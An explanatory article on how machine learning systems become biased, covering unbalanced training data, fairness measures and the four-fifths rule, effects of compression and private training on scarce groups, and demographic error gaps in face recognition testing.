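# How machine learning systems become biased: unbalanced training data, bias absorbed from human text, and unfamiliar inputs

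## How a system learns from data, and what counts as unfair

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that sorts job applications, programmers gather the files of past applicants and label each file with how that person turned out. They then run a procedure that searches for a rule connecting the files to the outcomes, rather than writing the rule themselves. The resulting rule is called a model, and it can score new applicants.

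Such a model can treat groups of people unequally even though nobody programmed it to. (A group here is any set of people who share an attribute such as sex, race, age, dialect or disability.) This is usually called algorithmic bias, but "bias" also has an older meaning in statistics, where an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. A bathroom scale that reads one kilogram heavy for everybody is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair to anyone. In the social sense, a system is biased if its results differ between groups in a way that people have good reason to object to. A model can have the social kind of bias without the statistical kind. For example, if managers rate women lower than they deserve, a model that predicts those ratings with no systematic error will also rate women too low.

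Job screening is a useful example because many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Charlotte Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. She argues that the data behind these tools do not sufficiently reflect all workers, and that qualified people can lose opportunities as a result. Whether missing data would have that effect depends on how training works.

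### Training minimises an average

A model contains adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple credit score to billions in a large language model. For each training example, the builders can compute a loss, a number that is small when the model's output is close to the recorded answer and large when it is far off. Training searches for the adjustable numbers that give the lowest average loss, and the standard procedure does this without regard to which group an example belongs to. The search usually goes in small steps, each of which shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

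Group size comes in through the average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat a population as a mixture of groups, so that the overall loss is a sum in which each group counts by its share:

overall loss = (share of A × average loss in A) + (share of B × average loss in B)

If group A supplies 90% of the examples and group B 10%, raising A's average loss by one point adds nine times as much to the total loss as raising B's by one point. A setting that lowers A's average loss by one point and raises B's by eight therefore reduces the total.

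A toy problem from the same paper shows this with numbers. Everyone in group A has the value −1 and everyone in group B has the value +1. The model must output the same number for everybody, and its loss on each person is the squared distance between that number and the person's value. If the groups are the same size, the best output is 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If group A makes up 90% of the people and group B 10%, the best output becomes the new average, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. Group A's loss drops to 0.2² = 0.04, while group B's rises to 1.8² = 3.24. The overall loss is 0.36, compared with 1 if the output had stayed at 0, so the model has improved by the only measure in use.

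The toy example is built so that no single number can suit both groups. When one setting serves everyone equally well, the weighting does no harm. Real models are far more flexible than a single number, and how much they must trade one group's accuracy for another's varies from task to task. But the trade-off does occur in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues point to speech recognisers that have high overall accuracy but systematically high error rates on minority accents.

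### Where bias enters

Averaging is only one way bias enters a system. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, divide the process of building a system into stages and identify six sources of harm within it. Suppose a large retailer builds a screening tool from ten years of its own personnel files.

Bias can arise before the retailer collects any data. If women have had fewer chances to gain the experience a job calls for, even perfectly accurate data will show them with less experience. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Better record-keeping cannot remove it, because the problem lies in the world the data describes.

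The retailer has files only on people who applied to it, and it knows the job performance only of those it hired. The training distribution is the population of cases from which the training examples come. A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the tool will be used on. For example, data from smartphone apps tend to underrepresent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Suresh and Guttag note that even when a sample mirrors the population, a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples, which may be too few to learn much from.

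Each file also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The retailer wants to know who does the job well, but it only has supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate one group more harshly, or watch it more closely and so catch more of its mistakes, the labels contain errors that put that group at a disadvantage, which is called label bias. With enough files, purely random errors in the ratings would average out, but adding files does not correct errors that consistently run in one direction.

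The features are the facts about each applicant that go into the model. Leaving out sex and race mostly fails to prevent bias, because other features give them away. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for that reason. For example, a postcode may reveal race, and attendance at a women's college reveals sex. A feature or combination of features that reveals a missing attribute is called a proxy. If the tool also reads free text such as cover letters, it probably relies on a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which learns the associations in that writing, including stereotypes.

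Besides the averaging, a single model relies on the assumption that one rule fits everybody, but the same fact can mean different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c differs in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group best, even when the groups are equally represented.

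The retailer will probably test its tool on files that it set aside at the start. Those files come from the same source as the training data, so anyone missing from the training data is missing from the test as well. Even if the test included them, a single overall score would hide the problem.

The last stage is using the tool. The retailer may open stores in another region, where applicants have different work histories, and the tool then scores applicants unlike those in its training data. This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift. Managers may also start using the score for something else, such as setting pay. Courts have done the equivalent with tools that estimate the risk of future crime, using them to help decide the length of sentences. The tool's choices also determine whose performance the retailer can observe, and those observations become the next round of training data.

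Distinguishing these causes matters because a fix for one can be useless against another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, and it favours men. He also adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. The first fix worked because the smile detector had too few examples of women. The hiring model already had enough examples, but the ratings were biased, and the new data from the same source had the same bias.

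### Measuring unfairness

Suppose the retailer's tool handles 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and we know which of them would do the job well. In reality, nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done, but the invented counts make the measures easy to see.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job, passed | 405 | 27 |
| Suited to the job, rejected | 45 | 23 |
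| Unsuited, passed | 45 | 3 |
| Unsuited, rejected | 405 | 47 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The tool is right about 884 people out of 1,000, an accuracy of 88.4%, which a vendor could advertise. But its accuracy is 90% for group A and 74% for group B. The base rate, meaning the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true, is 50% in both, so the groups do not differ in quality.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
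|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of suited applicants who pass | 405 of 450 = 90% | 27 of 50 = 54% |
| False positive rate: share of unsuited applicants who pass | 45 of 450 = 10% | 3 of 50 = 6% |
| Selection rate: share of all applicants who pass | 450 of 900 = 50% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Precision: share of those who pass who are suited | 405 of 450 = 90% | 27 of 30 = 90% |

The difference between the true positive rates, here 36 percentage points, is the equal opportunity gap. Hardt and colleagues proposed that it should be zero. In their example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The researchers also defined a stricter standard, equalized odds, which requires the false positive rates to match as well.

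Demographic parity requires the tool to pass the same share of each group, but its pass rates differ by 20 percentage points. Equal precision requires that, among the people the tool passes, the share who are true positives is the same in each group. The tool fully meets this requirement.

The vendor can argue that this is fair because a pass means exactly the same thing for both groups. A suited applicant from group B can reply that it is unfair because she had only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing, while a suited applicant from group A had a 90% chance. Both are reading the table correctly. I side with the applicant, but that is a judgment about what matters in hiring and can't be settled by arithmetic. The same disagreement can arise with other numbers. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that a score which is equally trustworthy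 in each group will not, in general, also satisfy equalized odds.

Demographic parity is appealing because anyone can check it without knowing who was suited, but a tool can easily satisfy it by selecting the wrong people. If the retailer passes 20 more people from group B, all of them unsuited, the selection rates match at 50%, but the 23 suited people it turned away remain rejected. Hardt and colleagues warn that something like this can arise naturally when a group has little or no training data. They also object that when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Both points are sound, though they assume a trustworthy record of who is suited. If the record consists of slanted ratings, the true positive rates are slanted too, and a tool can show no equal opportunity gap while repeating the supervisors' prejudice.

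### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies also compare selection rates when they assess employment decisions. Under guidelines that the EEOC (1978) issued with other agencies, officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. Group B's rate is 30% and the highest rate is 50%, a ratio of 60%, so the tool fails this test. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few people. If only ten members of group B had applied and three had passed, the ratio would still be 60%, but two more passes would have closed the gap.

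The 80% threshold has no deep justification. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance of 1972 and quote a recollection that it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Officials needed a quick screen without statistical tests. Courts now give those tests more weight. The rule also carries over poorly from hiring to loans, since the main US fair-lending regulations do not mention it. Watkins and Chen object to software toolkits that call the ratio "disparate impact", because under that legal doctrine a court also considers causes, the right comparison population and the employer's defence.

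The rule's official standing is also in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC has moved to rescind them, and the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact anyway. Employers can still calculate the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines.

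### Allocation and depiction

All these measures count decisions, so they capture unequal allocation of things like jobs, loans and hospital beds. A system can also do harm through unequal depiction, by portraying a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a search engine that disproportionately shows advertisements about criminal records next to searches for African American names. The advertisements lead to allocation harm if a lender sees them and turns an applicant down, but they show the stereotype to everyone who searches for those names even if no lender sees them.

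When a system depicts people, the right output is often unclear. In 2018, women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts but reinforced the stereotype, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. No true positive rate can be computed for such a page of images, so someone has to decide what it should show, and people who agree on all the numbers may still disagree about that.

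## Why a group that is scarce in the data gets more errors

Scarcity can hurt a group in two ways. First, a model with only a few examples from a group learns about it imprecisely, and more examples would help. Second, as in the toy problem, averaging makes a shared rule mostly suit the larger group, even with unlimited data, as long as the proportions stay lopsided.

### Too few examples

Suppose the retailer wants to predict job performance. Each year of experience adds the same amount in both groups, but the groups start from different levels. The model can learn the value of a year's experience from everybody, but it can learn a group's starting level only from that group's members. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out the expected squared error of a standard statistical fit in this situation:

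error for group g = noise × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and d is the number of features that the groups share. Uncertainty about the starting level adds 0.1% to the noise when the data include 1,000 members of the group, and 10% when they include only ten.

Rolf and colleagues propose that many models follow the same broad pattern:

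error for group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The term with n_g shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, and the term with n shrinks as examples from any group accumulate. The exponents p and q set how fast these terms shrink. The last term, δ, is the error that more data cannot remove. If the builders train a separate model for each group, τ is zero because the other group's data are not used. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects that, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters.

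To test the formula, Rolf and colleagues trained models on five datasets, varying the amount of data and the share from each group. In one task, the models classified pictures from two groups, animals and vehicles, by whether the subject travels by air or by land. Nearly all of each group's error depended on the number of examples from that group. The fitted exponent for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal pictures would cut the part of the error that depends on their number by about two-thirds.

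The total number of examples can affect a group's error more than the number from the group itself, as it did in data on book reviews, online courses and incomes. For reviews of history books, ten times as many history reviews would cut the part of the error that depends on their number by only 16%, while ten times as many reviews overall would cut the part that depends on the total by 57%.

These fitted numbers are rough, since quite different values can match the same results. The researchers also drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 reviews and used each to calculate the best mix of two genres for a new set of 40,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%. The formula also assumes that extra data never hurt, which is sometimes false. Leaving out one source of 7,401 harmless skin lesions improved a cancer detector's results on images from the other sources.

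Because of diminishing returns, the training set that gives the lowest average error contains a larger share of a scarce group than the population does. If the population is 90% group A and 10% group B, the best training set contains more than 10% group B, because the hundredth example from B lowers the average error more than the nine-hundredth from A. Under the formula, each group's best share is proportional to (its population share × σ²)^(1/(p+1)). If σ is the same for both groups and p is 1, the ratio is √0.9 to √0.1, or three to one, so group B should supply a quarter of the data. This calculation assumes that both groups have the same exponents, but the fitted exponents often differed. The general point still held in the picture task, where the overall error rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% of the training set.

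### One rule for two groups

Now suppose data are unlimited, so that every estimate is exact. Each applicant has a score, and the retailer passes everyone above a single cut-off. Half of each group is suited to the job. In group A, suited applicants score 2 on average and unsuited applicants score 0. In group B the averages are 1 and −1, perhaps because the test behind the score uses vocabulary more familiar to group A. The scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 1.

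The score separates suited from unsuited people equally well in both groups, but group B's scores are one point lower. The best cut-off, halfway between the centres, is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. A shared cut-off can't be best for both groups, so training puts it where the total number of errors is smallest.

| Training mix | Cut-off | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
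|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.92 | 86% | 53% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 93% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| Separate cut-offs | 1 for A, 0 for B | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

With the 90/10 mix, sharing a rule lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point for group A and by nine points for group B. A bigger sample would not help, because the best cut-off would still be 0.92 even if the retailer collected ten million files in the same proportions.

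An even mix equalises the error rates at about 19%, but the true positive rates still differ by 24 points, which an auditor who looked only at accuracy might miss. The gap remains because the groups suffer different kinds of error. In group A, 31% of unsuited people pass, while in group B, 31% of suited people fail. If 90% of real applicants still come from group A, the even mix also raises the error rate across all applicants from 17% to 19%, so a retailer that cares only about overall accuracy has no reason to adopt it. Separate cut-offs do better than either shared cut-off on every measure except group A's true positive rate, but they require the retailer to know and use each applicant's group.

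### When imbalance creates a gap

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove that imbalance creates an equal opportunity gap under much more general conditions than bell curves. They start with an ideal classifier that has unlimited data and is not given group membership. It passes anyone whose features give them at least a 50% chance of a positive outcome. This is the same as requiring odds (the chance of a positive divided by the chance of a negative) of at least 1, or log-odds of at least 0. The proofs compare this classifier with the one that would result if the data lacked a particular imbalance.

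Take unequal base rates first. Call the base rates π_A and π_B, and suppose π_A is higher. Now imagine adding true positives from group B until the two rates match. For people with features x, the log-odds rise by

log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω_B(x))

where OR is group A's odds of a positive divided by group B's, and ω_B(x) is group B's share of the positives who have those features. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so OR is 4. Consider a kind of applicant for whom half of the suited people belong to group B. Adding the missing positives multiplies the odds for this kind of applicant by 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Someone with a 30% chance of being suited has odds of 0.43 and fails under the original data. After the correction the odds are 1.07, and the same person passes.

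The rise is never negative, so the original data always produce the stricter rule. Whether the strictness hurts group B more depends on who stands just below the line. Ma and colleagues need three main conditions:

- Among positives just below the line, group B's share exceeds its share of all positives by at least some amount κ.
- Enough positives fall in that region, with a density of at least c.
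- Group B's true positive rate would not overtake group A's after the correction.

They also assume that no combination of features settles the outcome completely. The equal opportunity gap is then at least

κ × c / (ω_A × ω_B) × log(1 + 4 × (1 − α) × (π_A − π_B))

where α is group A's share of the population, and ω_A and ω_B are the groups' shares of all positives.

Group size can produce a gap even when the base rates are equal, as in the cut-off example. Let w be group B's share of the training data. As w grows, the log-odds for people with features x change at the rate

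g_A(x) × g_B(x) × (η_B(x) − η_A(x)) / (q(x,0) × q(x,1))

The symbols g_A and g_B are how common those features are in each group, and η_A and η_B are the chance that a person who has them is a positive. The denominator is the frequency of negatives with those features in the mixed data times the frequency of positives with them. Everything except η_B − η_A is positive wherever both groups appear, so the sign of that difference determines the direction. In the cut-off example, an applicant who scores 0.5 has a 27% chance of being suited if she belongs to group A and a 73% chance if she belongs to group B. A model trained mostly on group A estimates her chance at close to 27% and rejects her whichever group she belongs to.

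Suppose group A makes up more than half of the data, and the rate of change is at least c′ just below the line for every value of w between group B's actual share and one half. Suppose also that the rate isn't negative just above the line, and that the three conditions still hold with the correction now being equal group sizes. The gap is then at least

κ × c × c′ / (ω_A × ω_B) × (α − ½)

So it grows at least in proportion to how far group A's share exceeds one half, provided the constants do not shrink as that share grows. The cut-off example meets all of these conditions.

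In a real application nobody knows κ, c or c′, so the formulas are more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting its size. They also show that the two imbalances can have opposing effects. A low base rate in group B tends to make η_B lower than η_A, and in that case extra examples from group B can make the rule stricter.

Simulations with ordinary logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, support much of this. Ma and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and both base rates at 50% while they cut group B from 3,000 examples to 60. The gap generally widened, though predictive performance stayed fairly steady. When they lowered group B's base rate instead, the gap first grew and then shrank at the lowest base rates. It shrank because true positive rates were collapsing in both groups, so a small gap can mean that a system works badly for everyone.

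Perfectly balanced data doesn't guarantee equal error rates either. In the second row of the table, all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, but a gap of 24 points remains because suited people in one group have different features from suited people in the other.

### When group size makes no difference

If η_A and η_B are equal for every x, features predict the outcome identically in both groups, so the rate of change is zero and the size of each group has no effect on the ideal rule. For example, group B's scores may be lower on average, while a score of 0.5 means the same chance of being suited in both groups. Each file from group A is then as informative about group B as one of group B's own. Group B may still have a lower true positive rate because more of its suited members have weak scores, but changing the mix of groups will not fix that.

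Real models can depart from the ideal. A model that is too simple may fit best where most of group A's scores lie, and a small sample may contain hardly anyone with scores typical of group B. To test how often a group's share matters in practice, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took pretrained models and trained them further on sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments.

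The effect of adding a group's data ranged from none to substantial. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the additional training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had received none from that source. Common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share of the data, even though they were scarce in the earlier training or the model performed badly on them.

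How differently the model represents the groups internally did predict the benefit. Alloula and colleagues compare people with the same label, such as patients from both groups who have the disease, and measure the distance ε between the model's representations of them on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if only the model's final layer changes, altering the groups' shares of the training data can shift a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the shift in overall accuracy, so the shares hardly matter when the model represents the groups similarly.

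In an experiment with digits, a model had to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers varied the share of red and green digits, then the share of digits above and below five. Colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd, so changing the colour mix made almost no difference to accuracy. But accuracy dropped sharply for whichever range of digits became scarce, because a model that has rarely seen a 7 cannot work out from a 3 that 7 is odd.

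In two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of image raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points. This is good evidence that equalizing numbers doesn't always help, but weaker evidence that demographic balance is unimportant, because the models' earlier training had already included these groups and the researchers used coarse categories such as white and non-white. The effects were up to ten times steeper when the researchers retrained whole models or started from scratch.

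### Compression

A model can also lose accuracy on rare cases after training, when it is compressed. Companies often do this so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes parts of the network, and quantization stores its numbers with less precision. *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the loss: a model stores information about a scarce language less redundantly, so removing a few connections does more damage.

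Some of the clearest measurements compare languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the connections of Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model, lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025), quantizing Llama-3.1-8B, so that each of its numbers was stored with four bits, lowered its translation quality score by 0.3 points from French to English and 9.7 points from Malayalam to English. The lower a language's original score, the more it fell.

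Scarcity is probably only part of the explanation. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that three-bit storage raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 1.35 times its original level in English, 3.04 times in Japanese and 4.37 times in Arabic. Neither Japanese nor Arabic is a small language, and perplexity rose only a little more in French and Spanish than in English, so script and distance from English seem to matter too. The degree of compression also makes a big difference. In *Towards Inclusive NLP*, eight-bit storage changed accuracy by less than 0.3%, while pruning 40% of one model lowered it by 3.1% in English, 4.8% in Arabic and 7.9% in Kannada.

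Choosing which parts of a model to remove can introduce a further imbalance. Engineers often run sample text through the model and keep the parts that respond to it. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) examines models made up of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. The models retained their English whichever language the sample text was in, but retained their Lithuanian only if the sample included Lithuanian. Even then, removing half of the experts lowered most of the models' scores on a Lithuanian reading test by 6 to 15 points.

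An overall score can improve while one group's results get worse. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from a speech recogniser two at a time and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. After the first cut, the overall word error rate (roughly, the share of words it gets wrong) improved from 21.6% to 21.1%. For Black speakers, the only group whose results became significantly worse, it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. With eight layers removed, the rate was 51.0% for Black speakers and 26.5% for Asian speakers, and the gap had widened from 13.5 points to 24.5.

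But both groups' error rates had nearly doubled by then, so the ratio between them stayed close to two. The experiment also didn't vary how much speech from each group the recogniser had trained on, so it cannot show that scarcity caused the difference. When Kolluri and colleagues tested accents in English, Danish and Dutch recordings, the gaps persisted but did not clearly widen.

### Private training

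Outsiders can sometimes infer facts about individual records from a model's outputs, so some developers change the training procedure to protect the people in the data. The usual standard, differential privacy, requires that adding or removing one record change the probability of any result by no more than a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny amount. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) describes how the most common method of private training works. For each example, training computes a gradient, the adjustment that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. The private version shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, while one of length 4 is shortened to 1.

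Examples from underrepresented groups tend to produce larger gradients because the model has not yet fitted them well, so clipping shrinks their gradients more. The added noise also obscures the contribution of a few examples more easily than that of many. Earlier experiments reviewed by Demelius and colleagues found that even a large group can lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy if its data are more complex and its gradients larger.

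In their own tests, private training significantly lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. One of the four came close to testing scarcity directly. They removed about 90% of its images of the digit 8, and private training then widened the gap between 8s and 2s. Other measures of fairness often moved differently from accuracy, so reporting only one measure can easily mislead readers. A previous study suggested that the problem mostly disappears if developers choose settings such as the learning rate specifically for private training. Doing so narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the extra disparity on only one.

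Theory suggests that part of the conflict is hard to avoid. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives separate contributions to the disparity from clipping, data imbalance and differences in the size of the features that identify each group. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) focuses on memorisation. A model can handle a common case by learning a general pattern, but it may have to memorise details of an unusual one, and private training suppresses this memorisation.

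Memorised examples are also the easiest to detect from outside. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted a test record in a set of coloured digits and measured how much the trained model revealed about it. The privacy loss was 1.145 when the record belonged to a minority group and 0.043 when it belonged to a majority group. A defence that filtered out risky records removed more from the minority groups, and the model's accuracy on those groups then fell further.

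## Face recognition: the most thoroughly measured case

Government laboratories have tested face recognition on millions of photographs, so it is a good case for checking how much of the inequality in error rates comes from scarce data. Much of the public concern about the technology began with *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

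Those programs guessed people's gender but did not identify anybody. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) objected that many people cited studies of gender guessing as evidence against face recognition, which works differently. The three researchers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards, and set out to measure errors in face recognition itself.

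### From a photograph to a match

Unlike a program that guesses gender, a face recogniser has no built-in list of possible answers, and it usually has to handle faces that were not in its training data. The software first finds the face in an image. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about the person's identity. To compare two photographs, the software calculates a similarity score from their vectors. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person.

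Face recognition systems can make two kinds of error. In a false match, photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and in a missed match, two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Which error matters more depends on the use. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can try again, but a false match in a police search can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

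Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity so that photographs of one person get similar vectors and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. Suppose 5% of the people in the training set belong to group B and the rest to group A. If training compares people at random, only 0.25% of the pairs of strangers are both from B (0.05 × 0.05), while about 90% are both from A. Very few comparisons therefore train the network to tell members of B apart. It may learn to distinguish B's faces from A's but learn little about how B's faces differ from one another. Their vectors then end up too close together, and strangers from B get higher similarity scores than strangers from A.

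To illustrate the effect on error rates with invented numbers, suppose that strangers from group A score 0 on average and strangers from group B score 0.1. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Threshold | False match rate, A | False match rate, B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 |

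A small shift in the scores can change the false match rate greatly because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the curve, where the curve falls steeply. A stricter threshold makes false matches rarer for everyone but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates. The rates of missed matches need not differ much. If two photographs of the same person score 0.8 on average in both groups, with the same spread, then almost every genuine pair passes a threshold of 0.4.

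Group B would need a threshold of 0.5 to get the false match rate that group A has at 0.4. But Grother and colleagues report that the vast majority of systems use one fixed threshold for everybody. They criticise academic studies that compare groups' missed matches at equal false match rates, because this in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides the difference people would meet in practice.

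The rates in the table are for a single comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A police search compares one image, called the probe, with a whole database. In the simplest model of a search, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

where f is the false match rate and N is the number of records. Suppose the database holds 30,000 people from each group, and ignore false matches between groups. At a threshold of 0.5, a search for someone who is not in the database then returns a stranger 0.9% of the time for group A and 61% of the time for group B. Some search programs do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so this formula does not fit them. For those it does fit, the number of similar people in the database matters as well as the algorithm.

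Investigators sometimes set the threshold to zero and have the software return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search. Every search for someone who isn't in the database then produces false candidates, whatever group the person belongs to. The outcome depends on the person who examines the 50 faces. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task, and that their accuracy depends partly on how their own race and sex compare with those of the person pictured.

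### NIST's measurements

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. The mugshot records included race. The other sets included country of birth but not race, so the researchers used country of birth as a rough stand-in for race in 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

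False match rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the good-quality immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, though the gap was smaller than the one by race. Rates were also higher for children and the elderly. Rates of missed matches varied less, usually by a factor of less than three.

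These differences were common, but the researchers could not detect any difference in false positives for some of the highly accurate search algorithms. A buyer such as a police force or an airport can therefore learn little about a particular system from an average across 189 algorithms.

NIST has kept testing new algorithms. On its *FRTE Demographics* page, a table updated in March 2025 covers 50 groups, combining five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Testers set each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons between strangers produce a match overall. They compare people only with others of the same sex, age band and region, which is a harder test than comparing strangers at random.

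Even the top-performing systems still show large gaps between demographic groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a finding from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, about the top-performing system as of March 2025. False positives were 358 times as common for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, who had the fewest in this comparison. Comparing two extreme groups gives a larger ratio than comparing whole regions, and a ratio can be enormous even when both error rates are tiny. NIST published another update in September 2026. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading algorithms had changed but the differences between groups had persisted.

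### Testing the UK police's software

British police use face recognition to search for suspects after a crime. They compare images from CCTV, phones and social media with the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. On 4 December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published tests of two algorithms. *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) identifies one as the algorithm all forces currently use for these searches and the other as the one intended for a new national service.

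The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the current algorithm, made by Cognitec. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies but including some teenage police cadets. It mixed these with about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not.

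With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the testers applied a threshold. In the table below, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody, and the true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person.

| | False positive rate at 0.70 | False positive rate at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.85 | True positive rate at 0.90 |
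|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had a false positive rate about 25 times that of Black men. An auditor who compared only the three ethnic groups would have missed this, and one who compared only men with women would have seen rates of 1.5% for men and 3.8% for women. The figures are imprecise because the sample included only 60 Black women, and the standard error of their rate is 2.6 percentage points. The ratio between Black and white subjects, well over 100 to one, is even less certain because the white rate of 0.04% probably reflects one or two false matches, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

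The laboratory chose 0.8 for this comparison because the differences were large enough to measure there. The 9.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often real police searches go wrong. At 0.85 the remaining differences were not statistically significant, and at 0.9 there were no false positives.

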